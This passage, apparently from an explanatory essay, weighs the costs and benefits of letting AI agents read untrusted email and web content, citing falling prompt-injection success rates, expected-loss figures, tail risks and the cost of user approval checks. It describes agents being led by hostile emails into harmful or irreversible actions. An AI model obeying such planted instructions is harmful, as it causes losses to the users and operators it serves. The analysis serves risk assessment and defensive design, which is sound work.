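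Supporters of wider deployment can cite the rapid fall in attack success rates. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and 3.7 percent against Opus 5 in July. With safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a later review, reports further improvement against indirect injection.

Their best argument, though, is about what people gain from agents. If each of the email assistant's 100,000 users receives one hostile email a month, the expected loss is $1.08 per user. If time is valued at the average American wage, an assistant that saves its user two minutes a month is worth that risk. An assistant that couldn't read email from strangers would be much less useful.

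This argument holds only if the operator has the defenses that produced the low rates. VentureBeat warns that companies building directly on Anthropic's models don't get the safeguards in Anthropic's own products. At the 3.7 percent rate for Opus 5 without those safeguards, the shopping agent's monthly loss would rise from $12,400 to about $44,800.

The average also doesn't show whether losses are small and steady or large and rare. The email assistant's $100,000 of harm a month could come from 200 users losing $500 each, or from a 1-in-500 chance that one message fools every copy and causes $50 million in losses. An operator could budget for the steady losses, but a $50 million loss might bankrupt it, and insurers don't offer to cover that risk. As attack success rates fall, operators can therefore justify letting agents read more before they can justify letting them take irreversible actions.

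Asking for approval of every action would cost more than it saves. A user who sends 20 emails a day and checks each for five seconds spends 50 minutes a month, worth about $28, to avoid a loss of about $1. If the assistant asks only about the one email in 50 that goes to an unfamiliar address, the checks cost about 56 cents. They would pay for themselves if they prevented more than 56 percent of the harm, provided that software the agent can't change decides which addresses are unfamiliar.
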